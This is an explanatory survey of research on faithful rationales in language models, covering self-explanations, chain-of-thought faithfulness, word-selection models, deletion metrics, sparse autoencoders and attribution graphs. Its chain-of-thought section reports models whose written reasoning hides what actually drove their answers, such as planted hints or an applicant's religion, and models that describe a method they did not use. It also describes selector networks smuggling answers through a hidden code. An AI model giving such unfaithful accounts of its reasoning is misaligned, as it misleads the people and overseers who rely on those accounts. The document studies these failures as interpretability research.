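# Extracting Short, Faithful Rationales from the Internal Activations of Neural Networks

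## What is a rationale, and when is it faithful?

A rationale is a short statement of the reasons for one decision, such as a bank's note on why it rejected a loan. Neural networks now make many such decisions without producing a rationale. A network computes long lists of numbers as it reaches a decision, and researchers have developed various methods for turning these numbers into a few readable words. Most of this work concerns language models, which process and write text. It is harder to show that the words accurately describe the network than to produce them, because a false explanation can read just as well as a true one.

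### Tokens, layers and activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort them into several designs in *Towards Transparent AI*. The design behind most chatbots generates text by predicting each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an update for the vector at every position and adds it to that vector. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the rest comes from a block that works on each position alone. The vector at each position is therefore a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into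 a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is chosen using those probabilities.

An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one position. When a model with 40 layers and 5,000 numbers per activation reads a 500-token prompt, it computes 20,000 activations in the residual stream alone. These contain 100 million numbers, none of which is labeled.

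What counts as "the decision" depends on the task. For a spam filter it is a label, and for an exam question it is the answer. In open-ended writing every token is a decision, so someone who asks "why did it write that?" usually has to narrow the question before it can be answered. When a model acts as an agent with access to tools, the decision can be an action such as sending an email or deleting a file. The target model is the network whose decision someone wants to explain.

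### One decision, three rationales

In an invented example, an online shop uses a language model to handle refund requests. The model's instructions give customers 30 days to ask. A customer writes, "hi, lid of my kettle came cracked. bought it 45 days ago, been w you guys for years. can i get my money back", and the model refuses.

A rationale can be words selected from the input, here "45 days ago". It can be a list of named concepts, such as *late request* as a reason for refusing and *damaged goods* as a reason against. Or it can be free text, such as "The model refused because the customer asked after the 30-day limit."

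Selected words are easy to test by deleting them and running the model again, but they express some reasons badly. For example, lateness is a relation between the 45 in the message and the 30 in the instructions, and neither number means "late" by itself. A named concept can capture this relation if the list of concepts includes it. Free text can express almost anything, including details that correspond to nothing in the network.

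### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations that most later work relies on. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce the sort of reasons people give, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than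 with no explanation.

A rationale can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, yet every highlight would misrepresent what mattered to the model. Human ratings are also a flawed test of faithfulness, because people who could already tell how the model reasoned would not need the explanation.

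Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, measured the two properties separately. They asked four language models to classify movie reviews and pick out the words that supported the label. On the English reviews, three of the four models agreed moderately well with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Words chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces the output score back through the network to the input, showed little or no agreement with the human choices. Brandl and Eberle then masked each set of words and measured how far the model's confidence fell, a kind of test that researchers have formalized as comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The two sets had about the same effect, so the rationales that matched human choices much better were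 not clearly more faithful to the models.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. A short explanation leaves things out, so it will not match what the model does on some inputs. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which model and task, and on which inputs.

### In the input, in the activation, in the cause

"The customer was late" can mean three different things in the kettle example. The first is that the message mentions a purchase 45 days ago, which anyone can confirm by reading it. The second is that the activation at the last token of the message, halfway up the network, encodes that the request is late. Researchers usually check this kind of claim with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Suppose the probe separates late requests from timely ones almost perfectly on thousands of other messages,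 and outputs "late" for this one. The third is that the model refused because the request was late.

Suppose someone changes "45 days" to "12 days", and the model still refuses. They then restore the 45 and rewrite the message in full, formal sentences, and the model approves. Lateness was neither necessary for the refusal nor enough to produce it. The refusal depended on the casual writing instead. The original message does contain "45 days" and the activation does encode lateness, so the first two claims are true, but the causal claim is false. All three rationales were unfaithful, though the shop and probably the customer would have accepted any of them.

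A network can carry information that it doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. The network takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and outputs their sum. It has three internal units, which hold *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. Their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the output. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the answer is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers *i* + *j* perfectly, but the network doesn't use that value, because setting the unit to any other number leaves the answer at 9. It would therefore be wrong to explain the output by saying that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

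The same gap appears in real language models. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes experiments in which researchers used a probe to find a property such as part of speech, erased it from the model's representations, and measured the model's performance on its original task. Erasing a property that a probe could read very well did not always cause a large drop in performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that some of what a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening on the network. Some newer evaluations, such as *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026), distinguish whether a concept from a model's explanation is detectable in its hidden states from whether that concept influences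 the prediction.

### Why not ask the model?

The easiest way to get a rationale from a language model is to ask for one. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes the resulting explanation as the product of a further run of the network, conditioned on the answer already given. Nothing guarantees that this run uses whatever drove the decision, and it may produce a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

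*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an arithmetic example from earlier work at Anthropic. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku relied partly on something like a lookup table, with internal features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. This is how people explain addition, and the model's training data presumably included many such explanations.

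A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, can be unfaithful even though it comes first and can shape the answer. In a classic 2023 test, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as "(A)". The models chose that option more often on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Barez and colleagues report that the models never mentioned the pattern in their written reasoning and instead justified whichever option they had picked. In a follow-up, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua, Rees and colleagues, including Turpin, checked 1,040 biased answers by hand and found no acknowledgment of the bias for most of the biases they tested.

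Newer models, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, acknowledge hints more often than those models did. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 such open-weight models on 498 exam questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, another to a supposed earlier response by the model itself, and another to a stolen answer key. In 10,276 cases, a text hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. A separate model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The reasoning acknowledged the stolen key in 79.4% of the cases where that was the hint, but the supposed earlier response in only 35.5%.

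The exact percentages deserve little weight. A second classifier gave an overall rate of 82.6% on the same 10,276 cases, and for one model the two figures were 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test but 39% in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues that used less explicit hints. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59% for R1 with a professor hint alone, compared with 7% for the comparable DeepSeek model without reasoning training. It also reports that models switch answers 1% to 5% of the time for no particular reason, so some of the "unacknowledged" hints probably had no effect. A rougher keyword count by Young is more troubling for ordinary users, who often read only the final answer. References to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only about 28.6% of the final answers.

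Planted hints are artificial, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looks for hidden influences in more ordinary decisions about loans, hiring and university admissions. The paper's software proposes a factor that might matter, writes two versions of each application that differ in that factor, and compares the decisions. It reports a factor when the difference is statistically significant and the reasoning cites the factor in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. On 2,500 loan applications, a sentence indicating a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and the reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases. In one pair with identical finances, the model called the applicant's debt an insurmountable concern in one version and found it outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. The effects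 are small, and for about a third of the reported biases, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The reported factors include the formality of the applicant's writing, which makes the kettle story less fanciful than it may seem.

Barez and colleagues count completeness among the requirements of faithfulness, so they consider an explanation unfaithful if it leaves out a critical cause. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that any summary of a computation spread across a whole network must omit things, and that an incomplete account can be accurate about what it includes. They sampled many chains of thought for each question. The chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the professor hint was close to 90% for one small model, but below 50% for two others. Extra samples barely raised the chance of a mention for hints hidden in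 metadata or in a pattern of black squares. Their objection therefore explains some of the failures to mention hints but leaves many unexplained. It matters especially for short rationales, which omit nearly everything by design. These can reasonably be expected to include the factors that decided the case, such as an applicant's religion if it determined a loan decision.

Self-explanations can still help predict a model's behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave the explanations of 18 models to other models, which used them to predict the original model's answers on slightly different inputs (a test of counterfactual simulatability). The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. Explanations from an unrelated model that had given the same answer trailed by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so most of the benefit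 seems to require no inside knowledge of the model. Between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations misled every predictor. In one example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve into the men when the sexes were swapped.

According to *What Would Falsify It?*, two accounts fit equally well when an explanation omits a factor that changes the answer. The computation that produced the explanation may never have used that factor, or it may have used it even though the explanation doesn't mention it. Telling these apart requires looking at the activations, because more transcripts of this kind won't show what happened inside the network.

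## How are the decisive words of an input selected and tested?

In one approach, the model picks a few words from the input and then must decide using only those words, which serve as its rationale. This method is older than asking a model for its reasons.

### Select, then predict

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the version that most later work builds on. Two neural networks train together. The selector reads the whole text and keeps some of its words, and the classifier predicts the label from the kept words without access to the rest. Nobody marks the right words in advance. The selector learns only from a cost, which training makes as small as possible on average:

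cost = ‖prediction − label‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here zₜ is 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it drops it. The first term is the classifier's error. The second counts the kept words, and the third counts the switches between kept and dropped words, which penalizes scattered picks. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, which are in the range Lei and colleagues used, an unbroken four-word phrase in the middle of a review adds a penalty of 4 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0024. Four isolated words add 0.0060, because they produce eight switches instead of two.

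The test used beer reviews in which each reviewer had scored appearance, smell and palate separately. Annotators had labeled which sentences discuss which aspect in about 1,000 of these reviews. When the networks predicted the appearance score, 96% of the kept words came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a model that picked words by attention weight. For palate, the figures were 80% and 65%.

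These percentages measure plausibility. Beers that look good tend to score well on everything else, and this correlation was strong enough that Lei and colleagues trained on a subset of reviews in which it was weaker. Otherwise, a model could have predicted the appearance score from words about taste. A rationale made of those words would have been faithful, but it would have counted as wrong on this test.

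### How a selector can smuggle the answer

Researchers often describe the design as faithful by construction. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) says it guarantees that the selected features are the ones used for the prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019), a benchmark for rationales, calls such models "inherently faithful", but adds in a footnote that this assumes the selector and classifier are independent. In the original design they are not, because they are trained jointly to reduce a single loss.

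Suppose the selector, which reads the whole review, keeps a single comma if it judges the review positive and a single period if it judges it negative. The classifier would soon learn that a comma means "positive". The error would be close to zero, and the penalty would be 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0015, which is less than the 0.0024 for a four-word phrase. Training would therefore favor this code over a readable rationale. The classifier would still use only the comma, but the selector would have made the real decision, and the rationale would not show why.

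A less blatant version would be much harder to spot. If the selector classifies a review with both praise and complaints as positive and keeps only "delicious", the rationale looks sensible but doesn't show how the selector weighed the praise against the complaints. The selector can also pass information to the classifier through the positions of the words it keeps. Dai and Goebel replace dropped words with zeros and add position information afterwards, so their classifier can tell where each kept word stood in the text.

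A good classification score is weak evidence that the selection is sound. DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei's design on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained it once with the selector also learning from human rationales and once without. Without the human rationales, the classification score fell only from 0.917 to 0.903, but the overlap between the kept words and the human choices fell from an F1 of 0.692 to 0.379 (F1 runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match).

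One remedy is to train the selector first, on evidence that people have marked, and then train the classifier. This prevents them from developing a shared code, but the selector learns to imitate human choices. With either training method, the rationale explains a model built to produce rationales, so the design can't explain an existing target model.

### Selecting words by the activations they produce

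Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) object to the error term itself in *Breaking Free from MMI*. Rewarding the selector for the classifier's accuracy amounts to maximizing mutual information, which is how much the kept words reduce uncertainty about the label. This has diminishing returns. If a review contains "The food is very delicious" and "I like it very much", either phrase alone shows that the review is positive. Once the selector has found one, adding the other barely lowers the error, so training does little to encourage it.

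Liu and colleagues replaced a varying share of the words that people had marked in beer reviews with random words from the same review. The classifier's accuracy rose quickly as the share of marked words increased to about 60%, then more slowly.

Their alternative trains the selector using a vector from inside the classifier. The classifier computes this vector, Enc(Z), from the kept words, Z, before its last layer computes the label. Training alternates between the selector, which learns to make the vector as long as possible by minimizing −log ‖Enc(Z)‖, and the classifier, which continues learning to predict the label. The reasoning is that a trained network's weights respond to only some of the possible directions in its input space. Inputs that contain patterns the network has learned tend to line up with those directions and produce long vectors, while other inputs produce vectors close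 to zero.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single layer whose weight matrix has the rows (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The input (1, 0, 0, 0) selects the first row, so the output is (1, 1, 1), which has length √3. The input (0, 0, 0, 1) has the same length as the first input, but it selects the last row, so the output is (0, 0, 0), which has length 0.

On four sets of beer and hotel reviews, the F1 overlap with human rationales rose from 66.5% with the original objective to 72.7%, from 65.8% to 68.7%, from 46.8% to 48.6%, and from 35.6% to 39.8%. The new scores were 1.1 to 5.6 points higher than those of the best competing method.

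The method ranks words by their effect on an activation instead of on the output, so it is close to the methods that read activations directly. But the length of an activation vector doesn't show which label it supports. A complaint in a positive review can make the vector longer while counting against the label, and the last layer may not use part of the vector, as with the unit in the addition network whose output weight was 0. A long activation suggests that the network has detected something in the words, but those words may not have decided the label.

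Overlap with human choices doesn't show that a selection is faithful either. Liu and colleagues also tried both objectives on photographs of birds. In one example, the original objective kept a small part of the bird and a large area of water, and the network classified the photograph as "waterbird". The new objective kept the whole bird, and accuracy across the dataset rose from 81.3% to 86.5%, so it probably produced the better classifier. But the area of water may have accurately explained the first classifier's answer.

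### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues defined two tests based on deleting words, which work for any classifier and any rationale made of selected words. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on the full text x, and let r be the rationale:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model labels a review positive with a confidence of 0.90. Deleting the rationale lowers the confidence to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. With only the rationale as input, the confidence is 0.84, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. Both results are good, because a faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a lower score means that the rationale is more sufficient. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness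 means that the model became more confident without the rationale.

The scores need a baseline. For a movie review classifier, DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words at random and averaged the scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Comprehensiveness was 0.058 and sufficiency was 0.330, so even randomly chosen words receive some credit.

The tests can also give conflicting results on a single text. In the review with two positive phrases, "The food is very delicious" is sufficient by itself. But deleting it leaves "I like it very much", so the model's confidence hardly changes and comprehensiveness is close to zero, even if the model used both phrases.

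Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, search for words that pass both tests. They start with a trained classifier and give each word of a text a value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (kept). They then adjust these values until the kept words strongly support the label, the hidden words don't, and the kept part is short and connected. No second network trains alongside the classifier, so the two can't develop a code. However, the search may find words that pass both tests only because the model reacts oddly to text with missing words.

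### Deleting words creates unfamiliar inputs

For example, the proposed rationale for refusing the kettle message is "45 days ago". To measure sufficiency, a tester sends the model only those words. If the model still refuses with high confidence, the reason may be that 45 days is too late, or that the message doesn't ask for anything. To measure comprehensiveness, the tester deletes the phrase and leaves the rest. This is meant to remove a reason for refusing, but the model may now refuse because the message gives no purchase date.

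Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) note in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* that deleting words often leaves incomplete, ungrammatical sentences that cause irregular behavior. When they replaced the deleted words with placeholders, the sufficiency scores were similar. This suggests that the choice between deletion and placeholders matters little, but both kinds of text may be equally unusual inputs for a model.

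Brinner and Zarrieß fill the gaps with padding tokens, which models learn to ignore because they appear in training texts regardless of content. But padding normally comes at the end of a short text, so padding in the middle of a sentence is still unusual. They add random noise during the search to make it less likely to exploit such quirks. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model on inputs with the selected features removed instead. This makes the altered inputs familiar, but it tests a new model rather than the one that made the decision. Changing "45 days" to "12 days" avoids both problems, but someone has to think of a suitable edit for every case.

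### The criteria can disagree

Even if all the inputs were natural, the scores could conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that a different explanation of the same output can score best on each of three criteria: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity applies to explanations that give every feature an importance score. It is the average squared error of those scores as predictions of how much the output will change when the input changes.

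Their proof uses a model with four input features. With all four present, its confidence is 1.00. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers it by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Three explanations assign different importance scores to the features, and the two highest-scoring features in each form its rationale. With the model's scores rescaled to probabilities, the results are:

| Explanation | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
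|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | features 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | features 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | features 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Explanation A is best on infidelity, B on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness. A perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but features 1 and 2 on their own give a confidence of only 0.05, because the features in this model work mainly in combination. The example shows that the ranking of explanations can reverse from one metric to another, even in a model where adding a feature never lowers confidence. It does not show how common such reversals are in practice.

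Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria disagree because they test different claims, not because some of them measure faithfulness badly. For example, "The model refused because of '45 days ago'" can mean that the refusal depended on those words or that those words were enough for a refusal. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency the second. In the paper's analysis, each criterion combines three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. It expresses eight published criteria in this form, which covers only tests that change the input of a fixed model, not tests that intervene on the model itself.

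If the criteria test different claims, the choice between them depends on what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues examine the case of a US lender, which must tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. For decisions made by a machine learning model, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant and dividing the difference in risk score among factors such as credit history. The division uses Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change from one applicant's values to the other's. The lender then gives the factors with the largest shares as its reasons.

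Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. If the lender had the credit-use figure wrong, correcting it alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

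Ranking each factor by what happens when it alone changes fails in other cases. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a general rule for such interactions, but they are more definite about the reference applicant. Notices are partly meant to show people where they fell short, which favors a comparison with someone who only just qualified. The bank researchers' procedure allows this, but their illustration used a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile on every factor.

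### Informative words that do not help the model

Kamp and colleagues tested whether models are right more often on texts where the human rationale, the words people consider decisive, is also enough for the model. A low sufficiency score means that it is. They used four small language models and six datasets, covering tasks such as judging sentiment and detecting hate speech. The results leaned against their prediction that models would be right more often when the score was low. On the tasks where training with human rationales had helped most, the models were right more often on the 10% of texts with the highest scores than on the 10% with the lowest. The gap ranged from 1 percentage point for one model to 75 for another.

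Part of this pattern may come from how the score is calculated. Kamp and colleagues' illustration uses the model's probability for the correct label, whereas DeYoung and colleagues use its probability for the label it predicted. With the correct label, the score can be close to 1 only if the model gives that label a probability close to 1 on the full text, which means it classified the text correctly. The finding therefore doesn't show that informative rationales do harm, but it does undermine using a low sufficiency score as a sign that a rationale will help a model classify correctly. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score mostly reflects the influence of words outside the rationale, and they suggest renaming it "contextual impact". A model that relies on a shortcut elsewhere in the text will get a high score even when the human rationale is informative.

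Kamp and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed models' attention toward the words humans had marked as rationales, with mixed results. Average performance improved on 6 to 8 of 14 task variants, depending on the model. The clearest benefit was in recognizing arguments about topics absent from the training data, where BERT's F1 rose by 14%.

*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) reports a starker result for models that classify medical reports. The models did best when trained on full reports and worst when trained only on the passages that people had marked as rationales. Models trained on the reports with those passages removed fell in between. The annotators may have left out evidence that the models needed, or the models may have found patterns in the remaining text that no clinician would give as a reason.

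## Which concepts inside the network led to the decision?

If the refund model computes that the kettle request is late, that result exists only in its activations. To put it in a rationale, researchers have to break the activations into parts that stand for concepts and find which parts affected the answer.

### Rewriting an activation as a sum of features

Neurons, units that each compute a single number, are the obvious parts to examine. In a transformer layer, they belong to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block that processes each position separately. Early studies found many neurons with no single meaning, including one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network has more concepts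 to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of strengths h, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a fixed direction and adds up the results to give x̂, a copy of the activation. Each direction is a feature, and together they form a dictionary. Training minimizes a cost with two terms, which Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, use in essentially this form:

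cost = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|

The first term is the copying error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, much as a selector's loss penalizes the number of words it keeps. Chen and colleagues worked with small open models, including Pythia-2.8B, whose activations contain 2,560 numbers. They used dictionaries with four or eight times as many features.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 2), and the dictionary has three features: *late request* (1, 0), *damaged goods* (0, 1) and *warranty claim* (0.6, 0.8). A strength of 3 for *late request* and 2 for *damaged goods* reproduces the activation exactly. So does a strength of 1.5 for *late request* and 2.5 for *warranty claim*. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5 for the first solution and 0.4 for the second. Training therefore favors the second whether or not the network treats the message as a warranty claim, because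 neither term of the loss involves the network's decision.

### How features get names, and how the names go wrong

A trained encoder returns feature numbers and their strengths, such as "feature 8,112: 2.5". To name a feature, researchers collect the passages where it is strongest and ask a language model what they have in common. To check the name, they have a language model use it to predict the feature's strength on each token of some text, then correlate the predictions with the real strengths. When Chen and colleagues scored 50 features for each of two models under two kinds of prompt, the average correlations ranged from −0.013 to 0.056, where 1 would be perfect. A few features reached about 0.6. The features came from an early layer of old models, and GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, so current tools probably do better. Still, a label needs to be checked before it appears in a rationale.

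Some mistakes come from confusing what a feature represents with what usually follows it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature fires when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing* that they mistook it for a feature representing sums that end in 5, because of what came next in the example texts. They could catch the error because they could plot the feature's response to every sum of two numbers below 100. A feature for late refund requests can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every possible request.

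A label can also be broader than the feature it describes. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the contexts. Larger dictionaries tended to split concepts more finely. A specific feature can also be active in place of a general one, so that the general feature covers only something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". The model may therefore have recognized a US city even if *US cities* is missing from a list of active features.

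A sensible label also doesn't show that the network has learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

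Even a correct label shows only that a concept was present. To test its influence, researchers change the feature's strength, decode the result back into an activation and let the model finish its run. Chen and colleagues did this with math problems, copying features from a run whose prompt included worked solutions into a run whose prompt did not. Copying a small set of features raised the probability of the correct answer in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable effect in the much smaller Pythia-70M. The useful information was spread well beyond the features that differed most between the runs, so a short list of the top features would have left much of it out.

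### Tracing a path from prompt to answer

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to trace, one prompt at a time, how active features combined to produce the answer, something a list of those features does not show.

The first step is to train transcoders to replace the model's MLPs. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP when the model runs, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single activation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one.

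For the prompt under study, they then make the replacement match the original run exactly. They copy over the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from the others, along with the factors that rescale activations. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes back in as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. With these parts fixed, the direct effect of an earlier feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

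effect of s on t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the strength of s, and wₛₜ is the weight of all the direct routes from s to t. The input to t is the sum of the effects arriving at it, and t becomes active if this input exceeds a threshold.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph contains features for "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To use invented numbers, suppose "Texas" has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on "say Austin", while "say a capital" has a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.4. Multiplying strength by weight gives contributions of 2.0 and 1.2, so the total input is 3.2. If the threshold is 2.5, "say Austin" becomes active, but it would stay inactive if either contribution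 were missing.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the next step is pruning. The method ignores the signs of the effects and rescales those arriving at each node so that they add up to 1. "Texas" then supplies 2.0/3.2 = 0.625 of the input to "say Austin". If "Dallas" supplies 0.8 of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin" has a strength of 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Adding up the strengths of all paths between every pair of nodes gives

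B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A is the table of rescaled effects and I is the identity matrix. Nodes and connections with little total influence on the answer are dropped.

Ameisen and colleagues group the remaining features by hand. In a prompt where the model had to form the acronym "DAG", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered there, so the researchers put the three features in one group. They also tried automatic grouping, but no method was good enough for every case.

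For the Dallas prompt, the surviving path gives a one-sentence rationale: the model said "Austin" because "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" combined with the request for a capital. This is a hypothesis about the original model, since the graph describes the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by swapping the "Texas" features for "California" features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the intermediate step affects the answer. The rationale omits a weaker direct link in the graph from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

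### What the graphs leave out

Without the error nodes, the replacement only roughly approximates the original model. Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, after they excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident. Its error in reproducing MLP outputs averaged 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for Haiku's replacement, which had 30 million features.

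The error nodes make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret the part of the explanation that passes through them. In an example graph for the 18-layer model, 80% of the input to the nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the answer, came from features or prompt tokens (the "completeness" score). Only 61% of the prompt's influence on the answer followed paths with no error nodes. The unexplained share can be much larger on unusual inputs. When Haiku refused a request for malicious code written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

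Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%. For another acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, one with 55 nodes had 0.70, and one with 27 had 0.58. A one-sentence summary is shorter still, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the computation their simplified diagrams capture.

Fixing the attention patterns also hides why the model attended to particular tokens. When asked in which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers "B". The graph attributes this to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", but not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct. If the refund model compares 45 with 30 through attention, a graph could miss that comparison too. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has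 since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. The graphs also omit inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, and a graph of active features does not show that this suppression allowed the model to answer.

Interventions support the graphs' broad structure more than their details. In the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the feature for a final 6 changed only the last digit of Haiku's answer, from 95 to 98. Adding 9 to itself would give that 8, but by the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a final 9 should have produced 92, and it produced 91. Across many pairs of features, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. The replacement model's response to a change was reasonably close to the original's one layer later, but the discrepancies grew over further layers.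 In the case studies, the researchers usually tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect, which makes the tests more likely to succeed.

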